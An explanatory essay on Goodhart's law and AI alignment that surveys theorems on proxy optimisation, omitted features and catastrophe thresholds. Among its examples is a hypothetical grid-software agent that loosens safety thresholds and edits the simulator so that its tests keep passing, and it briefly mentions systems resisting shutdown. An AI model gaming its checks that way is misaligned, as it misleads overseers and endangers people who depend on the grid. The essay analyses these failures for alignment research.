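# Do Goodhart arguments for catastrophe apply to every goal specification, or only to reward maximisation?

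## The argument and what it assumes

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start using it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". The idea has since been applied far beyond central banking. For example, test scores are used to measure education and step counts to measure health, and each becomes less informative when somebody tries hard to raise it.

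Researchers who worry about advanced AI took up Goodhart's law because a machine that pursues a goal has to pursue some written-down or learned version of it, and that version is a measure. According to a well-known argument based on this point, a powerful enough optimiser working from an imperfect measure of what people want will drive the world to an extreme and terrible state. Different authors make this argument about quite different kinds of goal, and it may hold for some and fail for others.

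### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split the law into four mechanisms.

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest measurement also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A rule relating wind speed to height, learned near the ground, breaks down above the atmospheric boundary layer.
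- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link. Someone who sites windmills by a model of the wind, and then builds a great many of them, changes the wind.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India (possibly only a story), the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and some residents took up cobra breeding.

These kinds differ in how worrying they are. The regressional kind is unavoidable, but in the simplest model, where the noise follows a bell curve, it does no damage. As the selector demands higher measurements, the true value still rises on average, though by less than the measurement. One critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubted that the original law was about this kind at all. The extremal kind is the worrying one. *Embedded Agency* singles it out because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales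 up, often with little or no warning. The catastrophe argument is mainly extremal, but it also draws on the causal kind, since a system that acts on the world creates new situations as well as choosing among old ones. The argument doesn't require anyone to game the measure, as the cobra breeders did.

### Goals, rewards and maximisers

A goal specification is any formal statement of what a system should achieve or do. The true objective is what the designer cares about, treated as a function even if nobody could write it down. The proxy is the imperfect substitute given to the system.

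A utility function scores whole outcomes, or whole histories of the world. A reward function scores single steps, and the total of those scores over time is the return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, write the return of a history h = (s₀, s₁, s₂, …) as

r_γ(h) = r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

where r(s) is the reward for being in state s, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

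A reward maximiser is a special case of a utility maximiser, though people often treat the two as alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot might work for three days, earning a reward of 1 for each day that ends with the room clean (C) and 0 for each day that ends with it dirty (D). There are eight possible histories. Without discounting, which isn't needed over only three days, CCC has a return of 3, CCD has 2, DCD has 1 and DDD has 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, CCD has a return of 1.5 and DCC has 0.75. Either way, the return assigns a number to every whole history, so it is a utility function over histories.

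But not every way of valuing histories can be expressed as a reward on each day's state. Suppose the robot's owner cares only about an unbroken run of clean days, so that CCC is worth 1 and the other seven histories are worth nothing. The rewards would have to give CDD and DDD the same total, so a clean day would have to earn exactly as much as a dirty day, and CCC would then tie with every other history. Including a record of past days in the state avoids this problem but makes the state bigger. Whether rewards can express everything people want is disputed. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Silver and co-authors for the view that they can, and two papers from 2023 that challenge that view under specific formalisations.

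A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, and a maximiser is a system that picks a policy with the highest expected score. Real systems fall short of that, so theorists also speak of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the choice favours a high proxy score. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues define sets this pressure with a parameter k, the optimising power. It starts from an initial probability p(x) for each state x of the world, multiplies it by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the proxy score, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as k grows, nearly all the probability moves to the states with the highest proxy score.

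Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The human value is 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The proxy values are the same for the first three states, but the crash is mistakenly given 1.0. If all four states start out equally likely, the expected human value is 0.5 at k = 0, about 0.26 at k = 10, and less than 0.01 at k = 50. A single wrong proxy value is enough to cause this drop because it is the highest of the four.

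### Five premises

The catastrophe argument, laid out in full, assumes the following.

1. The proxy differs from the true objective.
2. The system scores outcomes. Its goal judges what results and is indifferent to the acts that led there.
3. The system maximises the proxy, or comes close.
4. The system can reach extreme outcomes, including ones its designer never considered.
5. The proxy stays fixed while the system works.

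The conclusion is that the system brings about an outcome that is terrible by the true objective.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue for something very close to this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In this literature, "consequentialist" goals score outcomes, while "deontological" goals score the acts themselves (their example is training a system to imitate human actions). They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that develops and maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is scored on a proxy that combines the number of outages with a check on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which trip when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes give the agent an excellent score but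 put the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

All five premises hold in that story. The proxy leaves out the safety margin, and it depends only on the outage count and the test results, however the agent obtained them. The agent searches hard for a high score, and it is capable. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. Nobody revises the goal partway through. They grant that an engineer who foresaw this trick could patch it, and that most published examples of reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its score, have been benign. But they worry that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

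The five premises don't entail the conclusion, because a proxy can differ from the true objective and still peak in the same place. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines a shorter version of the argument, about proxies that leave out some features of the world that matter. It says that maximising such a proxy drives the omitted features to their minimum, and that it is bad for all of them to be at their minimum, so maximising the proxy is bad. The first step is a theorem, given some assumptions about scarce resources, but the second is not a theorem, and Neth spends much of the paper looking for conditions that would support it. Every version of the catastrophe argument needs a similar reason to think that the outcomes that maximise the proxy are bad by the true objective.

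Only some of these versions involve reward. Neth uses a true utility and a proxy utility over states of the world, and Cross and colleagues use value functions over world states. The grid paper uses the term "reward function" throughout, but its reward function takes a whole outcome as input, which makes it a utility function in the vocabulary above. So showing that a system doesn't maximise a sum of rewards answers only one form of the argument.

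The most quoted short statement doesn't mention reward either. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to an online discussion at Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable, as with the genie in the lamp or King Midas. In the longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he measures the quality of decisions by "expected outcome utility", so he assumes premise 2 from the start. Premise 4 appears in the sentence after the one about the genie, where he writes that a highly capable decision maker with an internet connection to most of our infrastructure can have an irreversible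 impact on humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute reproduced that sentence. Russell's wording is much more careful than the versions that circulate. He wrote "often" and "may be", and "highly undesirable" is a much weaker claim than the end of the world.

### How bad is the outcome?

Results about proxies come in at least three strengths, and authors don't always say which one they have proved. Suppose the best attainable world scores 100 on the true objective, the world with the system left idle scores 60, and a world arranged without any regard for human preferences scores 2. Then an outcome of 80 falls short of the best attainable world but is still better than leaving the system idle, 55 is worse than leaving it idle, and 5 is a catastrophe.

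In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it harms it. They prove that which one applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

Whether maximising a proxy makes the world worse also depends on where the world started. In a toy example of Neth's, true utility is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy counts only happiness, and resources limit the non-negative quantities x and y to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy gives x of about 4.25 and y of 0, so true utility is about 4.25, when about 6.64 was attainable. That is a decline if the world began at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, but a small improvement if it began at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4.

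Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using two reference points. Baseline value is what the world would be worth if nobody deployed the system. A catastrophic outcome must be worth less than this, but that isn't sufficient, since a robot that knocks over a vase also leaves the world below baseline. They therefore add orthogonal value, the expected worth of a history of states that is statistically independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible distribution (for instance, a state drawn uniformly at random at every step). An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value. In the numbers above, 55 has gone about 9 per cent of the way and 5 about 95 per cent. The paper doesn't use the worst possible outcome as a reference point because it describes a malicious system, whereas the usual fear concerns an indifferent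 one.

Marklund and colleagues set the reference points differently in their grid paper. The upper one is the best that a policy can do on average with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The lower one is what a capable system achieves when it maximises a goal unrelated to those wishes. The two can be far apart. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly generated goal would make the world unrecognisable. The threshold for catastrophe can be almost anywhere between the two values, right up to the upper one, in which case even a slight decline would count as catastrophic.

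Cross and colleagues use "catastrophic" in yet another sense. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser that meets their definition and every starting distribution, expected human value ends up at or below η as optimising power grows without limit. Because η can be any level below the best, a proxy that reliably sent the second train at the railway junction on a pointless detour would be 0.7-catastrophic, though most people would call that a delay rather than a catastrophe. Without the prefix, "catastrophic" means the worst possible state, which is a stricter standard than in either of the other two papers. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) considers an extinction-level Goodhart's law and notes that earlier papers on Goodhart's law did not directly address which models could be informative about it.

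For any goal, we can therefore ask whether it makes all five premises true and, if so, how bad an outcome the argument supports. The argument seems to apply straightforwardly to a system that wants as much as possible of one measurable thing, for ever. It is much less clear whether it applies to a rule against certain acts, or to a goal so trivial that every outcome scores the same or that shutting down satisfies it.

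## Why features left out of a goal are pushed to extremes

Russell remarked informally that an optimiser will often push unconstrained variables to extreme values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this remark into a theorem about a simple model world. They sometimes call the robot's goal in that world a reward function, but it scores whole states, so the theorem doesn't depend on reward maximisation.

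### A world with a limited budget

A state s in the model is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the world that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function C measures the resources a state uses, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that raising any feature while the others stay the same raises true utility. The second is that raising any feature uses resources that the other features also need.

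The designer gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route it takes. All five premises of the catastrophe argument are true in this world by construction. The premise readers have questioned is the third, full maximisation. One commenter on an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest that summarised the paper, wrote that maximising expected utility isn't a great model of what AI systems will do by default.

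The paper's running example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimises, true utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two features the proxy includes.

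Suppose all four features have a lower bound of zero. In the best feasible state, each feature is at 5, for a total utility of 20. In the state that maximises the proxy, ad revenue and engagement quality are each at about 7.07 and the other two features are at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Maximising the proxy therefore lowers utility if the system began with plenty of diversity and well-being, but the result is still about 70 per cent of the best attainable utility.

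### Why the omitted features fall to their lower bounds

The first theorem is that if the robot settles in some state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose an omitted feature is still above its lower bound. The robot could lower that feature a little without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on it. This would free resources that the robot could use to increase a feature the proxy does count, and the proxy would rise. So the state didn't have the highest feasible proxy value, and the robot wouldn't have settled there.

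Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, with its budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and lower bounds of zero, shows how large these trades are when the proxy counts only happiness. Suppose the world starts at x = y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units. The robot can use the spare units to raise happiness to about 3.58 without touching beauty. After that, more happiness means less beauty:

| Beauty y | Most happiness x that the budget allows | True utility |
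|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up one unit of beauty adds about 0.42 units of happiness, giving up a second adds 0.17, and giving up a third adds only 0.08. The robot makes all three trades because any gain in happiness raises its score, however much beauty is lost. True utility rises from 6 to 6.58 and then falls to 4.25.

If the world starts at x = y = 2 instead, there is much more slack. The robot can double happiness to 4 and leave beauty at 2, which takes true utility from 4 to 6. Then it slides down the same path to 4.25, which is much worse than if somebody had stopped it halfway. (These are the most favourable routes. The model also allows the robot to cut beauty first.)

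One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), complained in the published reviews that the assumptions about everything strictly increasing were "doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader could miss this. The assumption about cost is the more questionable of the two, because it rules out any omitted feature that helps to produce a feature in the proxy. For example, a factory manager who maximises output has a reason to keep the workers reasonably healthy even if the goal never mentions health, because sick workers produce less. In the model, making the workers sicker always frees resources for more output. The theorem therefore covers only omitted features that compete with the proxy. The usual worry about very capable AI is that almost everything would eventually be in that position, since machines could replace the workers,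 but the theorem doesn't establish this.

The theorem also applies when true utility doesn't rise with the features the proxy counts. Neth points out that the proof requires this only of the proxy. Suppose people care only about x, and the designer uses y as a stand-in because the two have usually been correlated. If x and y compete for resources, a robot that maximises y will drive x to its minimum. The past correlation doesn't prevent this, because the robot breaks it by giving up x to get more y.

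### What "arbitrarily costly" means

A feature at its lower bound isn't necessarily a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the resulting state may even be optimal. Their second theorem is about when it is bad. They call a problem u-costly if the robot's optimisation is bound to bring true utility down to u or lower in the long run, and they look for a condition under which this holds for every u, however low.

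The condition is that, for every level u, the states that fit the budget and are worth at least u form a compact set. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. So if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or reach a world worth less than u. This condition does not include the lower bounds on the features.

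The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy and every feature the proxy omits, there is some number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever that feature's lower bound is below B.

Compactness is sufficient for the following reason. Because the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set. Lowering the omitted feature slightly from that state frees resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. The new state is feasible as long as the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough to allow this, and it has a higher proxy value than any state in the set. So a robot that pushes the proxy towards its maximum must eventually leave the set, and true utility then stays below u.

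In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose that beauty could go down to −10, which would be hideous. The robot would push it to −10, because that would raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, the most the budget could ever allow. True utility would fall to about −5.7. If beauty could go down to −1,000, true utility would fall to about −996, and the robot would have given up a thousand units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

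Diminishing returns cause this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the extra true utility from a small increase in the feature, divided by the extra cost. At x = 4.25 and y = 0, the sensitivity of beauty is 19 times that of happiness, so a small amount of resource moved from happiness to beauty would add 19 times as much utility as it does now. They prove that compactness holds under three conditions: each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows, and shrinks towards zero; utility and cost are both sums of separate contributions from each feature; and the marginal cost of every feature stays above some positive number.

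Without diminishing returns, maximising the proxy may also maximise true utility. In a second example from Neth, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot drives x to its minimum, as the first theorem requires, and this is what people would want. Giving up a unit of x loses one unit of utility but allows another unit of y, which adds two. With lower bounds of zero, the robot ends at x = 0 and y = 5, which is the best feasible state. If x could go down to −100, the robot would reach y = 105 and true utility would be 110.

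Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in their introduction that optimising a fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people "arbitrarily worse off". The theorem behind this claim compares different worlds. For any level of utility, it guarantees that in a world with a low enough lower bound on the features, the robot will take utility at least that low. It doesn't show that a single world keeps getting worse without limit, as the phrase suggests, because the lower bounds in any one world limit how far the features, and so utility, can fall. The recommender example can't illustrate unlimited loss either. The sum of squares rises with each feature only while the features are above zero, and no state with a sum of squares of 100 or less has a total utility below −20.

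### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth's first of two objections to compactness is that it is too weak. Compactness holds in the example of happiness and beauty, but a robot that starts at x = y = 2 still improves the world, because beauty can't go below zero. So compactness alone doesn't show that a robot in our world would make things worse. We would also have to know how far the omitted features can fall.

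His second objection is that compactness is too strong, since it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If no state is worth less than some number v, then the set of affordable states worth at least v contains every state that fits the budget. That set stretches to infinity, because the budget allows any feature to be as low as you like, so it isn't compact. But there may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail even if there is. Neth replaces x + y in his example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. People's ranking of the states doesn't change and the robot ends up in the same corner, but compactness no longer holds.

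I think the second objection is less damaging than the first. A utility function with a floor can't become arbitrarily low, so a condition for arbitrarily low utility must exclude it. But most people who fear a catastrophe want to know whether the robot would make things much worse than they are now, not whether the loss would be unlimited.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. Both concern the actual lower bounds.

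- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its lower bound in the starting state, and the starting state has higher true utility than every feasible state in which that same feature is at its lower bound.

Given Minimal Balance, the first theorem implies that a robot that maximises the proxy won't reach the best feasible state. Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy is like a deal that suits only the people present, and a fair deal would hardly leave everyone who was absent with nothing. The condition doesn't always hold, though. Suppose the budget is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and x is the omitted feature. Raising x uses so much of the budget, and adds so little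 utility, that the best feasible state has x at zero. Compactness holds there but Minimal Balance fails, and neither condition guarantees the other.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition, and it implies that true utility falls below its starting level. It holds at x = y = 3, where true utility is 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails at x = y = 2, where true utility is only 4. Neth's everyday example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by making each paper slightly less significant. But if its papers had no significance at all, its research would be worse than it is today, however many it published.

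Actual Balance has the advantage of depending only on which states are better than which, and it even allows for states that nobody can compare. This partly answers another NeurIPS referee, who doubted that a list of numbers mapped to a single value could capture human preferences over broad, general tasks. But it also means that Actual Balance doesn't determine how bad the outcome is. With the bounded utility function above, the robot that starts at x = y = 3 lowers true utility from 0.998 to 0.986, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the function 1/(1 + e^−20(x+y−5)), which ranks all the states in the same way, true utility drops from almost 1 to almost 0. Actual Balance holds in both cases. To show that the decline is a catastrophe, one has to argue that a state with some omitted feature at its lower bound is *far* worse than the present, whatever happens to the other features. That is easy to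 believe about breathable air, but much harder to believe about the number of flower beds.

Neth offers two measures of the damage for people willing to put numbers on utility. Ideal proxy loss is the best feasible utility minus the utility the robot delivers. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility the robot delivers. In his example, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 if the starting state is x = y = 3, and −0.25 (a gain) if it is x = y = 2. The ideal loss is also the most utility it would be worth giving up to learn the true utility function and maximise that instead.

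### Holding features still and stopping early

Omitted features reach extremes because the robot trades them for other features, so one remedy is to forbid those trades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that must keep every omitted feature at its starting value, and whose proxy is true utility with those features fixed. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the example of happiness and beauty, such a robot would start at x = y = 3, raise x to 3.58 while y stayed at 3, and stop.

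They admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. A NeurIPS referee objected that doing so may not even be desirable. If a tree is growing nearby and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting it to keep its height constant.

Neth considers three other remedies and finds serious problems with all of them. The first is to drop the proxy and require only that the system's preferences obey the axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity (if it prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c). A system that obeys these axioms maximises some utility function, but that function could still lead it to kill everyone. The second is to keep revising the proxy as the world changes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse. Their version requires somebody to measure how much each feature matters in each state, and people use proxies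 because they can't do that.

Neth finds the third remedy, which he calls "chill optimization", the most plausible. The designer uses the best proxy available, watches whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops the optimization as soon as they get worse. The designer then looks for a better proxy and starts again. In Neth's example, a robot that started at x = y = 2 and used up the slack first would stop with true utility at about 6, instead of continuing until it fell to 4.25. This requires much less knowledge from the designer, who has to know only whether true utility is rising or falling.

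Even that may be hard to know, because the harm may appear late or a decline may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. A system may also resist being switched off, although Neth thinks this problem is easier to solve than writing down the right proxy for every state. The remedy also works only if the robot does its damage gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot may take any route, the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off immediately, since it might wreck an omitted feature straight away for a tiny gain in the proxy.

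### Goals that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

Cross and colleagues examine whether the problem persists when the goal includes every feature that matters. They define a tradeoff proxy as one that depends on all the features people care about and rises with each of them, as true utility does, but may exchange one feature for another at different rates than true utility. They also give separate results on proxies that are wrong about only a small share of states.

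Maximising a tradeoff proxy guarantees an outcome no worse than the worst point on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states that no other feasible state dominates. One state dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. A system that maximises the proxy never ends up in a dominated state, because the dominating state would score higher.

Cross and colleagues prove that optimising a proxy can lead to an outcome as bad as the worst point on the frontier. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if it brings expected human value to η or lower as optimising power grows without limit. Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of feasible feature values is bounded and includes its edge. Under those conditions, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less. For the harder half of the proof, they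 take an arbitrary point on the frontier and build a surface that touches the feasible set only there. They shape the surface so that no point on it dominates another, which lets them use it as a contour line of a proxy that rises with every feature. The chosen point is then the unique best feasible state according to that proxy.

They illustrate this with a restaurant run by an AI agent whose goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can serve many cheap meals or fewer good ones. At one extreme of this tradeoff, it serves the most meals and satisfaction is zero, so a proxy can increase with satisfaction and still lead the agent to sacrifice all of it.

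The size of the loss depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose there are two features, a and b, neither of which can be negative, and the constraint is a² + b² ≤ 25. The true value is 2a + b, but the designer swaps the weights and uses a + 2b as the proxy. The best feasible state has a true value of about 11.2. The state that maximises the proxy has a ≈ 2.24 and b ≈ 4.47, with a true value of about 8.9. Getting the relative weights wrong by a factor of four therefore loses about a fifth of the attainable value. With a + 10b as the proxy, the true value is still about 6.0.

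The worst point on this frontier is a = 0, b = 5, where the true value is 5, so no tradeoff proxy can do worse than that. A few unusual tradeoff proxies lead to this point, such as b + a³/100. This proxy rises with both features, but when a is small, increasing it adds too little to the score to make up for the lost b, and the maximum is at a = 0. A proxy that omitted a would lead to the same state. The worst feasible state is a = b = 0, where the true value is 0, but no tradeoff proxy leads there because every other state dominates it.

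Corollary 6.1 gives the shapes of feasible set for which some pairing of true value and tradeoff proxy leads to the worst feasible state. The set must contain a point that neither dominates any other point nor is dominated by one. One example is a tilted rhombus, whose top-left and bottom-right corners have this property. If people prefer the top-left corner and the proxy is highest at the bottom-right, optimising the proxy minimises human value. Cross and colleagues, who drew the example, concede that such shapes aren't very natural.

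In a simpler case, a system must divide a fixed sum of 5 between a and b, with nothing left over. More of one means less of the other, so no division dominates another. If the true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, the system picks a = 0, b = 5, the worst possible division. That makes the proxy "catastrophic" as Cross and colleagues define the word. But the true value is still 5, and the best possible division is worth only 10, so whether the result is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense depends on what those numbers represent. If a and b can instead each reach 5 without affecting the other, one state dominates all the rest and every tradeoff proxy selects it.

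The theorem is about whether a bad proxy exists, and Cross and colleagues say they haven't shown that one is likely. Showing that would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, which their model doesn't include. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note on the same question, grants that small changes in values usually have small effects, for instance when a smooth bowl-shaped function represents the values. It nevertheless states, as a belief and not a result, that a non-trivial fraction of the approximations that might end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe, and that a non-trivial fraction would turn out well.

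For ordinary mistakes in the weights, giving a feature too little weight does far less harm than giving it none. The earlier example of happiness and beauty, with the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, shows this if beauty can now fall as low as −1,000. A robot whose proxy omits beauty reduces true utility to about −996, compared with a best attainable 6.6. If the proxy is x + 0.1y, which gives beauty a tenth of its proper weight, the robot stops with beauty at about 0.86 and true utility at about 5.0. Even with a hundredth of the proper weight, it stops with beauty at about −2.3 and true utility at about 2.0. Each further reduction in beauty adds less happiness than the one before, so a robot that gives beauty even a very small weight eventually stops reducing it.

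## How exactly a goal would have to be specified

How exactly a goal has to be specified depends on the kind of error it contains. In the example of happiness and beauty, a goal that gives beauty even a hundredth of its proper weight avoids nearly all of the damage. But Cross and colleagues prove that with other kinds of error, a goal can be right about almost every state of the world and still lead to the worst one.

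### One wrong state

In their model, researchers train a system until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f. Then they let the system optimise the world. Cross and colleagues want results that hold for many kinds of optimisation, so they define an optimiser by what it achieves and leave open how it works. An optimiser takes a starting probability distribution that leaves no part of the world out and turns it into a new one, which depends on the proxy g and on the optimising power k. It must meet four conditions:

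- At k = 0, the distribution stays the same.
- As k rises, the expected proxy value never falls.
- As k grows without limit, the proxy value becomes certain to exceed any level below the highest one possible.
- As k grows without limit, the expected proxy value approaches the highest one possible.

The last two conditions are equivalent if the proxy is bounded. The formula from the railway example, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(k·g(x)), meets all four conditions. So does a system that picks one of the top-scoring states whenever k is above zero.

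A proxy is η-catastrophic only if every such optimiser brings expected human value down to η or lower. This requirement is demanding because an optimiser may jump to any top-scoring state, so all of those states must be worth η or less to people. A proxy that gives a paradise and a wasteland the same top score isn't catastrophic in this sense, though a system using it could still choose the wasteland.

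The simplest test applies to a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1. A proxy g passes if the probability that it differs from the true value f at a uniformly random state is at most β. Suppose that f ranks some states above others and gives none a perfect 1. By Theorem 4.1, a fully catastrophic proxy, one that leads to the worst state, can then pass if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is enough to allow one wrong state. The proof uses a proxy that equals f everywhere except at the worst state, where it equals 1. A smaller β would exclude this proxy, but it would also exclude everything except f itself.

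The railway junction has four states, and the proxy is wrong only about the crash, so β would have to be below 1/4. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 states, and the test would have to rule out an error in even one of them.

Theorem 4.2 is about people who regard some states as perfect and who give at least three different values overall. If m states are perfect, a fully catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if β is at least (m + 1) divided by the number of states. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, for example, the proxy has to be wrong about at least 101 states. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem doesn't count ties as catastrophic. The proxy can't give any state more than 1, so a worst state with a score of 1 would only tie with the perfect states, unless the proxy were wrong about all of those too. Ties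 are excluded because some optimisers would settle on a perfect state. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, Cross grants that at any level of error, many proxies lower human value under some optimisers and not under others.

A rare error is harmless when optimisation is weak. Suppose a world has a million states, all equally likely at first, and the proxy correctly gives all but one of them a value of 0.9. The remaining state is the worst, but the proxy gives it a 1. With the optimiser from the railway example, the probability of the worst state is about 0.015 per cent at k = 50, 50 per cent at k = 138 and 99.8 per cent at k = 200. If the world had a trillion states instead, the error would be a million times rarer, but the probability would reach 50 per cent at k = 276, which is only twice as much optimising power.

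### A spike that tests will miss

Real states of the world vary continuously, and small disagreements about their value shouldn't matter. Cross and colleagues therefore give a second model, in which a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. These could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. Both value functions are continuous and reach 0 in some state and 1 in another. The researchers sample states from any distribution they choose that has a probability density. A proxy passes if the probability that it differs from f by more than α is below β.

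By Theorem 5.1, some fully catastrophic proxy passes for any f, however small α and β are. The proof constructs such a proxy in four steps.

1. Trim f slightly at both ends, raising values below some small number λ to λ and lowering values above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. If λ is at most half of α, no value moves by more than α.
2. Choose a state that people value at 0, and add a narrow spike there that reaches 1 at its tip. Because of the trimming, no other state scores as high.
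3. At some other state, add a narrow spike that points down to 0, so that the proxy still covers the whole range.
4. Make both spikes thinner until the probability that a sampled state falls inside one of them is below β.

As optimising power grows, the probability concentrates around the tip of the upward spike, where human value is 0. In a world with many dimensions, the spike needn't be very thin for tests to miss it. A ball of radius 0.1 in a ten-dimensional world takes up less than a billionth of the volume, so a million test states chosen uniformly at random would almost certainly all fall outside it.

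The researchers could rule out this proxy by testing the worst state. If there is only one worst state and they always test it, no proxy that passes is fully catastrophic. But Cross and colleagues point out that proxies leading to states only slightly better than the worst would still pass.

As with their theorem on tradeoffs, Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the proxy with the spikes "not particularly natural" and expect that under a strict test, the most natural proxies would serve people well. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, so one could estimate the risk by assuming that simpler proxies are more probable. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can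 make a given proxy's probability arbitrarily large or small.

The spike's location also matters. The proof puts it exactly on the worst state, but there is no particular reason for an error in training to fall there. If it fell on a random state, a strong optimiser would bring about that state. This would be harmless if most possible states were about as good as the present one, but nearly as bad as the worst state if almost all possible arrangements of the world are worthless to people.

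### The largest error and the average error

Both tests limit how *often* the proxy is wrong. A limit on how wrong it can be in any state would be much more useful. If g is never more than ε away from f, then maximising g leads to a state with at most 2ε less human value than the best one, because g can be at most ε too high for the chosen state and at most ε too low for the best state. At the railway junction, where the best state is worth 0.9, a proxy that is never off by more than 0.1 leads to a state worth at least 0.7, so it can't lead to the crash.

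*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* accepts that a condition of this kind rules out the worst proxies, but argues that nobody could guarantee in practice that a proxy meets it. The largest error depends on every state, so changing the proxy in one tiny region can make it very large. Testing a sample of states can show that the average error is small, but the error could still be very large in a state that wasn't tested.

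A guarantee doesn't require accuracy everywhere, however. Errors matter when the proxy overrates a bad outcome or underrates all the good ones. Suppose a designer gives one good outcome a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. This goal is wrong about nearly every outcome, but a maximiser that can bring about the good outcome will do so. The designer would only have to describe one outcome, which seems much easier than describing everything people value.

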